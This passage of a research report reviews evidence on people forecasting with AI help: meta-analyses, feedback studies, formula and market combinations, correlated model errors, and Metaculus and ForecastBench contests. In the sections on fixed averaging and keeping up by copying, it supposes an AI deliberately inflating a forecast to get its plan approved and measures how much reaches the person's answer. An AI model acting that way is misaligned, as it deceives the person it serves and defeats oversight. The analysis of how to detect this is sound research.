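Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be right, but giving the AI the same weight on every question can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person always gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.2. The better forecaster of the two has a typical error of 0.8, the other has a typical error of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. If the person is the better forecaster, the final forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.53, which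 is lower than the person's own 0.64. If the AI is the better forecaster, the final forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.74, which is higher than the AI's 0.64.

The later review, which covers an almost entirely different set of studies, found the same pattern with generative AI. Removing unusual experiments reduced the pairs' shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20 standard deviations. In the same review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants. The 991 people in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment came from a crowdwork platform, so their gain might understate what more committed forecasters would get. However, the comparison between crowdworkers and other participants was exploratory, and the two groups may have done different tasks.

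*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a tournament in forecasting how well live Kickstarter campaigns would do. Teams that combined people and AI did not beat the best model working alone, but that is a demanding standard if nobody knows beforehand which of the models will be best.

### The Max Planck reanalysis

In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues, a team led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, argued in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the conclusion of the 2024 meta-analysis was too pessimistic. They reviewed its 74 papers and found that most participants had no chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included any conditions with such feedback.

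The reanalysis kept the original effects and compared those with feedback to those without. The table reports effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the pair beat the better partner.

| Conditions | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
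| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that people who saw an AI's explanations but never learned the right answers did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. People who got both explanations and feedback did better than that benchmark on average, but the interval includes zero. The difference between these two groups is better supported, at 0.60 with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help people mainly when feedback lets them learn which explanations to trust.

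None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons, such as easier tasks. The researchers checked whether the factors in the original meta-analysis explained the difference and found that the direction of the results held, but they say only new experiments can establish the cause. An earlier version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), made a stronger claim in its title than the more carefully worded published version does.

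That version's supplement lists the ten papers with feedback, only four of which tested explanations. One of the four is the study by Bansal and colleagues. Riedl and Weidmann found that people using the AI in that study did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. When they allowed for the particular questions chosen, the pairs' advantage over the better partner held up for the reviews but not for the logic questions. A positive average in the reanalysis therefore doesn't show that feedback taught people to catch the AI's mistakes. Some of it may come from people learning that the AI is usually right and following it more often.

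### Learning from practice

The reanalysis includes little forecasting, and none of its ten papers with feedback asked about political or economic events. In the closest ones, participants predicted the results of basketball games, without explanations from the AI, or whether a defendant would commit another crime. In nearly all feedback conditions, participants learned the correct answer after every trial. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release on the study, also leaves open whether the findings apply to language models.

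Berger and colleagues warn that feedback teaches little when it is late or noisy, and in forecasting it is usually both. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time, an assistant always says 70%, and a person always says 50%. The person scores 0.25 on every question. The assistant averages 0.21 but scores 0.49 whenever the event fails to happen, so it looks much worse than the person on three questions in ten. About 84 questions have to resolve before the assistant's average lead is twice its standard error. In a picture-labeling task where the AI was right 90% of the time and the person 60%, with unrelated mistakes, about 15 pictures would be enough.

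*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) gave people conversations with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. When participants received feedback, their reliance on the different assistants diverged over the trials. In a second experiment with the same materials but no feedback, participants' reliance did not change, and even the unhelpful assistant was still highly persuasive at the end. People who started out more confident were harder to persuade, whether or not their confidence was justified. Each additional 10 points of initial confidence reduced the odds of persuasion by about a quarter.

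The other study used probabilities and Brier scores, as forecasting tournaments do. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people judged the chance that a pictured cell was a blast, a type of immature cell. They first did 100 trials with feedback and no AI, then trials in which they gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's. According to the title, an AI whose probabilities were wrong improved people's calibration, meaning the match between their stated probabilities and how often they were right. The best assistant for training forecasters may therefore not be the one that gives the most accurate advice.

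Forecasters could practise on questions that have already resolved, and so get feedback as quickly as these participants did. But a language model that had access to the answers would look far more accurate during practice than on real forecasts, and people would learn to trust it too much.

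## Combining human and machine forecasts by formula or market

People who decide for themselves how far to trust an assistant often give good advice too little weight and fail to recognise bad advice. An alternative is to collect the person's forecast and the machine's before either has seen the other's, then combine them by a rule. The simplest rule is an average. Other rules give more weight to the source with the better record. People and programs can also trade in a market whose price serves as the forecast.

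### When averaging helps

Suppose the bus director and her AI each forecast whether complaints will end within a month on two routes, and complaints end on both. The table compares the case where she and the AI are unsure about different routes with the case where they are unsure about the same route.

| Forecaster | Route 1 | Route 2 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 90% | 50% | 0.13 |
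| AI unsure about the other route | 50% | 90% | 0.13 |
| Average of the director and this AI | 70% | 70% | 0.09 |
| AI unsure about the same route | 90% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Average of the director and this AI | 90% | 50% | 0.13 |

All three forecasters are equally accurate, but averaging helps only if the director and the AI make different errors. Someone who knew which of the two different forecasts to trust on each route would have scored 0.01. The average achieves a third of that improvement without that knowledge.

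### Statistical models and a paid crowd

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency whose earlier tournament identified the superforecasters, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether statistical models could improve a crowd's forecasts. This large-scale test took place before language models could forecast well. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated that volunteers on SAGE, one of the competing platforms, gave the machine's forecast a weight of only 0.14. SAGE also used a formula to combine human and machine forecasts after people had submitted theirs.

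*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the competition's second trial, which ran from April to November 2019. It had 1,085 participants and 398 questions, such as what petrol would cost in Nairobi that November. SAGE had 547 of the participants, and about two-thirds of them could see machine forecasts on the 177 questions that had them. The other 538 participants formed a control group on a separate platform without machine forecasts or charts of past data.

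SAGE's formula kept the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on each question. It gave more weight to people who had good records, revised their forecasts often in small steps, or wrote detailed reasons. It then added the machine's forecast, which counted as much as eight average forecasters on questions about a regular data series and four on other questions.

The best SAGE method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control method's 0.3398. (The competition's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so these numbers look worse than the others in this report.) But the machine forecasts in the formula contributed only about 3% of that advantage. Nearly a third came from a better way of combining human forecasts, which would also have helped the control group. The remaining two-thirds came from adding the forecasts of SAGE's own participants to those of the control group.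 Some of these participants had seen machine forecasts, but including them also doubled the size of the crowd, and the analysis does not separate the two effects.

Machine forecasts had more effect on questions that suited SAGE's strongest model. On those questions, the combined forecasts of people who could see machine forecasts were 6% better than those of people who couldn't, and including the machine's forecast in the formula added another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant by itself. The machine was more useful when there were few human forecasts. When the researchers deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen participants, accuracy fell less if the formula included the machine's forecasts.

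The small gains are surprising, because the best statistical model and the best human-only combination did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. The gains may have been small partly because the models made a few extremely bad forecasts, some of them due to faulty data.

Benjamin and colleagues also tried to predict whether the machine or the crowd would do better on a given question, but found no feature of the questions that clearly helped. Late in the trial, when hundreds of questions had resolved, they trained a program to make this prediction. Given one question on which the machine had beaten the crowd and one on which it had not, the program picked out the first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

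### Language models and a human crowd

In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) combined language models' forecasts with each other and then with people's forecasts. They asked 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions while 925 people were forecasting the same questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, between October 2023 and January 2024.

The median of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the human forecasts. The difference was not significant, but with so few questions the test could only rule out differences larger than about 0.08. The combined models also did no better than GPT-4 alone, which scored 0.15. One reason is that the models shared an error. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

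In a second study, the researchers reversed the usual roles by giving the human crowd's forecasts to the models as advice. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 each made a forecast, then revised it after being shown the human median. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The paper gives the improvement as 17% to 28%. But a simple average of the model's first forecast and the human median scored 0.12, significantly better than either model's revised forecasts. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

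The paper does not give the human median's own score in the second study, so it doesn't show that averaging the median with GPT-4's forecast improved on the median. The average may have been less accurate. If GPT-4's Brier score was 0.17 and the average's was 0.12, the formula for the Brier score of an average implies that the median scored better than 0.12 unless it typically differed from GPT-4's forecast by more than about 32 percentage points. If the median was more accurate than the average, the models gave human advice too little weight, as people do with AI advice.

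### Adding an AI forecast to a market price

Prediction markets are a much harder standard for an AI to beat than the median of an online crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model each search the news and make a forecast. A supervising model then looks for points where they disagree and searches for evidence to settle them. A final correction moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

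On ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers also built a test from 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each.

| Test | AI alone | Market price alone | Combination | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
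| Actively traded markets (1,610 forecasts) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |

In the actively traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. The AI's forecasts therefore contained information that the traders had missed or underweighted. On the easier questions, the price added nothing to the AI's forecast, although 76 questions are too few to be sure. The researchers fitted the weights to the data, but the exact weights made little difference. Calculated from the published scores, a plain average of the two would have scored about 0.107 in the actively traded markets.

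A market price is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, because some traders may have consulted language models. If so, the price already partly reflects AI forecasts.

When a language model read the system's ten forecasts and used its own judgment to combine them, its answer was less accurate than their plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervising model did better than the average, but it could search for new evidence on the disputed points, and the system used only the revisions in which the model was highly confident.

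### People and programs in one market

A market can also combine human and machine forecasts. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it, so the weight of each opinion depends on how much money its holder bets. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) used such markets to forecast whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The replication results were not yet public.

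The markets ran in April 2023 with agents much simpler than a language model. Each agent represented one of 402 earlier replications and bet that a similar study would turn out the same way. It judged similarity from 41 features, such as the strength of the statistical evidence and where the study was published. The human traders were academics and doctoral students from the relevant fields. They could read the papers and had $25 to trade in each market.

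The researchers measured error as the distance between the final price, read as a probability, and the outcome. Each field had five studies, and only three fields also had a market without agents.

| Field | People alone | Agents alone | People and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Economics | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Sociology | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Political science | – | 0.48 | 0.39 |
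| Education | – | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Marketing | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The hybrid market was less accurate than the agents alone in marketing and education, and much less accurate than people alone in psychology. It was the most accurate in sociology and political science, and almost exactly as accurate as people in economics.

None of the markets run by Chakravorti and colleagues forecast well, though they conclude that hybrid markets generally match or beat the alternatives. Their published prices imply a Brier score of 0.249 for the agents and 0.246 for the hybrid over all 30 studies, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In the three fields that had all three kinds of market, people alone scored 0.244, the hybrid 0.258 and the agents 0.262.

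The price in the agents' market was above 50% for all 30 studies, and 17 of them replicated. In the hybrid market, people pulled the price below 50% for five studies, and they were right about two and wrong about three. The hybrid market was therefore on the right side of 50% for 16 studies, one fewer than the agents' market. Five cases are far too few to measure skill, but they give no sign that people could tell which of the agents' forecasts were wrong.

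### Errors that models share

Combining several AI systems is cheaper than recruiting a crowd, but it helps less if the systems make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured how similar the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave a probability for each question, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, 1 or 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with an average of 0.77. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the average was almost the same (0.78) after removing questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty.

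When three equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts lowers the mean squared error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if the errors were uncorrelated.

But the figure overstates how far the models share mistakes, because the outcome is part of every error. If an event has a 50% chance and two forecasters both say 50%, they will have identical errors whatever happens, although neither made a mistake. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on these questions and the models between 0.16 and 0.18. If about 0.084 of each model's score came from the uncertainty of the events, that alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5. The rest would have to come from shared mistakes or from recent news that none of the models had. For the same reason, the paper's comparison with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters is fair only if the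 earlier research measured errors the same way.

Evidence from other tasks also suggests that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a test question wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of such questions, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. More accurate models also had more errors in common. If that holds for forecasting, adding a second model's forecast will become less useful as models improve.

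Telling copies of one model to forecast in different styles does not seem to solve the problem of correlated errors. Qian (2026), in *Nous*, worked out the trading styles of 100 accounts on Polymarket and wrote them into instructions for AI forecasters. The forecasts became slightly more varied, but their errors were just as correlated and their average was no more accurate.

### How a shared assistant can weaken a crowd

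If many people consult the same assistant, its errors enter all their forecasts, and averaging the forecasts does not cancel them out. For example, each person in a large crowd might have a mean squared error of 1, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two people's errors. They all consult one AI with a mean squared error of 0.5 and errors unrelated to theirs.

| Weight everyone gives the AI | Each person's error | Error of the crowd's average |
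|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Giving the AI's forecast a weight of 0.67 minimises each person's own error, cutting it by two-thirds, but makes the crowd's average less accurate than if nobody had used the AI. The best weight for the crowd is about 0.3. An organiser who collects unaided forecasts can add the AI's forecast at that weight afterwards, but can't easily remove it from forecasts that people have already adjusted.

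Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and colleagues that found a conflict between individual and collective accuracy. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their choices more alike, and they contributed less of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experiments, groups that used AI were far less effective than groups without it. Giving different people different advice reduced the harm. By contrast, the GPT-4 Turbo experiment found no consistent damage to crowd forecasts, although its six questions were too few to settle the matter.

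*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether language models had influenced the crowd's forecasts on Metaculus. It examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards those the models would produce. They had, but no more than would be expected from the crowd moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the crowd was unaffected.

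The same paper found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas is a very small sample, but models may well have learned these biases from people's writing. In that case, averaging a person's forecast with a model's would leave the biases in place.

### Accuracy without knowing who is right

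A person can improve a combined forecast without being able to supervise the model. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, language models were better overall than human experts at a neuroscience forecasting task. Adding a human to a team of models always helped when the formula gave more weight to more confident answers, but not always when it ignored confidence. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that combining diagnoses from doctors and language models gave better results than using either alone. The people in these studies had information the models lacked, and in the neuroscience task their confidence helped show when they had it. A formula can use that information even if nobody on the team can tell when a model's answer is wrong.

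*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a rule in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, casts the deciding vote. The researchers applied the rule to over 41,000 existing decisions in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average, although it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

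| When the AI and the first person disagreed | Correct final answers with AI advice | Correct final answers with a second person's vote |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The rule was more accurate than advice because people who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second person agreed with the AI far more often when it was right, but also accepted more than half of its errors, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. Over all cases, the rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, it would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time, and it would do worse than advice on any set of questions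 that an AI deliberately answered misleadingly.

A fixed average has a similar limitation. Over hundreds of plans, the average of the director's forecast and the AI's might be more accurate than either alone. But if the AI inflated one forecast to get its plan approved, the average would include half of the inflation, and nothing in the calculation would alert her.

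## Whether assisted forecasters keep pace as AI predictors improve

How much weight a person should give an AI's forecast depends on the AI's accuracy, which has changed quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) compared language models with people on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the site's general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. A year later, a team of AI forecasters and a team of experts finished too close together to tell which was better.

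### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments in which its professional forecasters, who earned the title with good records on the site, answer the same questions as AI forecasting programs, known as bots. Metaculus merges each side's forecasts into one team forecast, usually by taking the median. It then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

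score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of 0 is a tie. The table shows the average scores that Wilson reports for each season, and the last column converts them back into probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome |
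|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% below the professionals' |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% below |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% below |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% below |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% below |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% below |

The bots improved unevenly. Their worst result came in the fourth season, and nearly all of the improvement came between then and early 2026. The margins of error are wide, so the true change may have been more gradual, but these results give little basis for predicting the next season. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and in neither season of 2026. The summer result (p = 0.935) implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots may have been a little worse than the professionals or a little better.

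Individual professionals did worse against the bots too. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since all 274 summer bots combined scored −12.08. Metaculus chooses the ten best by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so lucky guesses on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team.

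Wilson reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) that in spring the professionals scored higher than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions. When the bots won, however, they often won by larger margins. This suggests that the two teams were still making different mistakes. If so, an average of their forecasts might have beaten both.

AI systems have also begun to do well in contests open to everyone. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. Preseen's system had come third in that spring's Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, which was still running. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports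 that an AI went on to win it, the first to do so. But de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests, because the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilled.

### ForecastBench parity and its critics

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same test gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These differences are not statistically significant, but that does not establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

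Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices. AI systems matched the superforecasters on those in May, partly because they can look up a great deal of data. The other half come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters' median on these. Parity came slightly earlier than November 2026, the date the institute had projected in October 2025 by extending the trend.

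The comparison has little data on superforecasters. Dominus counts 39, who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems have answered other questions since, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the institute uses the market's error to measure the difficulty of questions from prediction platforms, and a statistical model for the rest. If the market's error is 0.10 on one set of questions and a superforecaster's is 0.08, the superforecaster gets the same credit as an AI with an error of 0.05 on a set where the market's is 0.07.

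This adjustment assumes that beating the market by 0.02 is equally hard on both sets. Dominus found that it isn't, because forecasters do better against the market when its price is close to 50%. But correcting for this in the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006. On the market questions, the superforecasters' adjusted error was 0.0173 below the market's (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and Cassi's was 0.0220 below (0.0055 to 0.0403). The difference is far too small to rank one above the other.

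Neither lead over the market is statistically significant after Dominus's correction for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Parity on these questions therefore means that people and AI added similar amounts to a forecast they had both been given, and doesn't show that either would do as well without that forecast.

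The published index can also mislead readers who compare scores from different months. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts never changed, because the institute rescales the index as harder questions enter the pool. Comparing April's human score with August's top AI score of 76.6 would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were still ahead.

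The sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast*, published a week after the announcement, objects that the institute compared improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The company also doubts that the market questions test judgment about unusual events, since they include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get many attempts, and the top scorer among many equally good entries will look better than it is through luck alone.

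Several of these objections do not apply to the Metaculus tournaments. The professionals made new forecasts each season and could read one another's forecasts and comments. In spring they had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The two sides still finished about level, although only on questions that resolved within months. When Good Judgment wrote its reply, it could cite Metaculus's statement that professionals had led every tournament "by a large margin", but Metaculus published the spring result less than six weeks later.

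The institute promised a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. A new round would remove the two-year delay, but Good Judgment expects the delay to build up again unless the institute also lets people work in teams and update their forecasts.

### How a fixed weight falls behind

When an AI's forecasts improve, the forecasts people make with its help do not necessarily improve as much. Suppose the bus director's own forecasts have a mean squared error of 1, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She always gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.4, which is about the average weight in the city-manager game. By the error formula, the mean squared error of her final forecasts is 0.6² plus 0.4² times the AI's, or 0.36 plus 16% of the AI's.

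| AI-alone error | Assisted error | Share of the gap closed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.46 | 149% | −0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.04 | 0.37 | 66% | 0.33 |

With the weakest AI, the forecaster closes more than the whole gap because the two forecasts are of similar quality and their errors partly cancel. The pair outperforms the AI alone until the AI's error falls to about 0.43, after which the AI alone is more accurate. The AI's final improvement, from an error of 0.25 to 0.04, reduces her assisted forecast's error by only 0.03, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from her own first forecast.

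If her errors were correlated with the AI's, she would do worse with a weak AI, but the share of the gap she closed would still fall as the AI improved. With a correlation of 0.3, the shares would be 117%, 70% and 63%.

Real people give more weight to an AI that improves. The SAGE volunteers did so only slightly, and the people who saw an AI succeed and fail at grammar and travel questions revised their opinion of it about half as much as they should have. If the director raised the weight she gives the AI by half as much as the best weight rises, her weight would go from 0.40 to 0.50 and then to 0.58. Her error would fall to 0.32 and then 0.19, much lower than 0.40 and 0.37. But the remaining gap would grow, from −0.18 to 0.07 and then 0.15.

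### Keeping up by copying

The director can keep pace if she gives the AI's forecasts enough weight. For the same three AIs, the next table shows the lowest weight at which she would match each one, the weight that minimises her error, and how much that best weight would improve on copying the AI. The last column shows what happens if the AI inflates one forecast by 20 percentage points and she gives it the best weight.

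| AI-alone error | Lowest weight that matches the AI | Best weight | Error at best weight | Gain over copying | Inflation that reaches her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 12 points |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 16 points |
| 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 19 points |

By the last row she has closed the gap, but she contributes almost nothing. She gives her own view 4% of the weight, so she passes on 19 of the 20 points of inflation. If she had kept her old weight of 0.4 on the AI's forecast, she would have passed on 8.

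She would do better to vary the weight she gives the AI's forecast, relying more on her own where the AI is wrong. But a better AI gives her fewer chances to do this. If both sets of errors follow a normal distribution, her own forecast is closer to the truth on 43% of questions with the weakest AI, 30% with the middle one and 13% with the strongest. As the AI's errors become rarer, she gets less practice at spotting them, and a habit of deferring to the AI hurts her accuracy less.

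As the AI improves, even perfect discernment would eventually make little difference to a director's average score. A director who always knew whether her own forecast or the AI's was closer, and submitted that one, would have errors of 0.29, 0.15 and 0.033 with the three AIs, from weakest to strongest. A director who always copied the AI would have errors of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. The difference is large with the weakest AI but less than 0.01 with the strongest, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary forecasting experiment. A test of oversight therefore depends more on the arm with planted bad advice as the AI gets stronger.

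### Whether the professionals used AI themselves

The Metaculus professionals probably consult language models, at least to some extent, in which case the tournaments compare bots with assisted experts. The spring 2026 rules, as Wilson describes them, hid the bots' forecasts from the professionals but did not ban AI tools. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Good Judgment also uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to drafting reports.

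The meaning of the tournament scores depends on whether the professionals used AI. If they worked without it, the scores show only that unaided experts have lost their lead, and the same people with a good assistant might still be ahead. If they used it heavily, the scores are the closest available measurement of the remaining gap over time. In that case, assisted experts' lead would have shrunk from 20 points to almost none within about a year, moving the remaining gap from well below zero to about zero. They would not have kept pace, even though they had not yet fallen behind.

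Ruling out either reading would require a record of what each professional consulted. Metaculus could easily settle the question by asking its professionals to log their AI use or, better, by banning AI tools for a randomly chosen half of them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given the same forecasters assistants of different strengths, or compared superforecasters using a current model with that model alone. The GPT-4 Turbo experiment varied both the strength of the assistant and the instructions it received, and the Polymarket pilot spread four models over only fourteen teams.

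The closest evidence comes from the mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. GPT-4o scored 32 percentage points higher than Llama, but people using GPT-4o scored only about 8 points higher than people using Llama. Llama's users outscored the model alone by about 32 points, and GPT-4o's users did so by about 8. A fixed weight would produce this pattern, but the questions were not forecasts, different people used each model, and a ceiling on accuracy may have limited the gain from the stronger one.

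Comparing results from different studies can't reliably show whether people fall behind as models improve. People with GPT-3.5 closed almost four-fifths of the gap in the fact-checking experiment, while people with the stronger GPT-4 closed about 22% in Auckland. The tasks alone could explain this difference, because the fact-checkers saw a verdict and an explanation for every claim, but the Auckland participants had to decide what to ask a chatbot about 24 effect sizes.

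The 2024 meta-analysis is somewhat more informative because it pools many studies. It found that human-AI pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This fits the idea that human help loses its value as AI improves. But the meta-analysis compares tasks that are easy for AI with tasks that are hard for it, so it can't show how a forecaster answering the same questions would respond to a better assistant.

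A direct test would randomly assign each forecaster an older model on some questions and a newer one on others, and record both models' own forecasts on every question. It would need many questions. In spring 2026, the professionals led by 1.25 points on the 99 shared questions on Metaculus, with a margin of error of 3.6 points either way. Distinguishing that lead from zero would have taken about 830 questions. Early differences between a strong and a weak assistant would be larger and easier to detect, but testing whether an expert still adds anything to the best model would require measuring small differences.

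### The comparison with chess

In their paper on the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues compared forecasting with chess. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a strong player working with a program could still beat a program playing alone. As the programs improved, people who changed a program's move became more likely to make a mistake than to correct one, and human help stopped mattering.

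The error formula gives a reason to expect the same in forecasting. A person can improve on an AI's forecasts only if the correlation between their errors is below a limit, and that limit falls as the AI improves. For the three AIs in the tables, the limit is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the actual correlation is 0.3, the director can improve on the first two AIs' forecasts but should leave the third's unchanged.

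In chess, the player and the program both see the whole board, so the player has no private information to add. In forecasting, by contrast, the director may know about a new school that is missing from the AI's traffic records. That knowledge can remain valuable however well the AI reasons, but she could use it without making the forecast herself, by telling the AI about the school and copying its revised answer. She would then have contributed a fact, but she would be no better able than before to judge how the AI used it.

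In chess, people can also learn quickly when human help no longer improves a program's play, because a game ends within hours and programs can play thousands. Forecasters get slow and noisy feedback, so they could go on adjusting an AI's forecasts for years after their adjustments had begun to make the forecasts less accurate.

### Whether people still add accuracy

Good Judgment argues for keeping people involved mainly because they can forecast independently of the market. It cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low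 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The company argues that an AI anchored to the market will repeat its every overreaction. It says superforecasters avoided doing so in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and traders concluded that interest rates would stop rising.

This human advantage is plausible, but the evidence for it is slight. The Federal Reserve meets eight times a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions. On the September cut, a forecast of 92% scored 0.0064 and one of 100% scored 0. If the true chance had been 92%, the bolder forecast would still have scored better 92% of the time. The AI's dependence on market prices may also be specific to one system. Bridgewater's AI forecaster, for example, had information that was not in the market price.

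Good Judgment also reports that it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its client work, though it calls this a small sample. It keeps people involved in all of that work. None of its evidence compares superforecasters who use an AI with the same AI alone, and the case for combining them needs that comparison.

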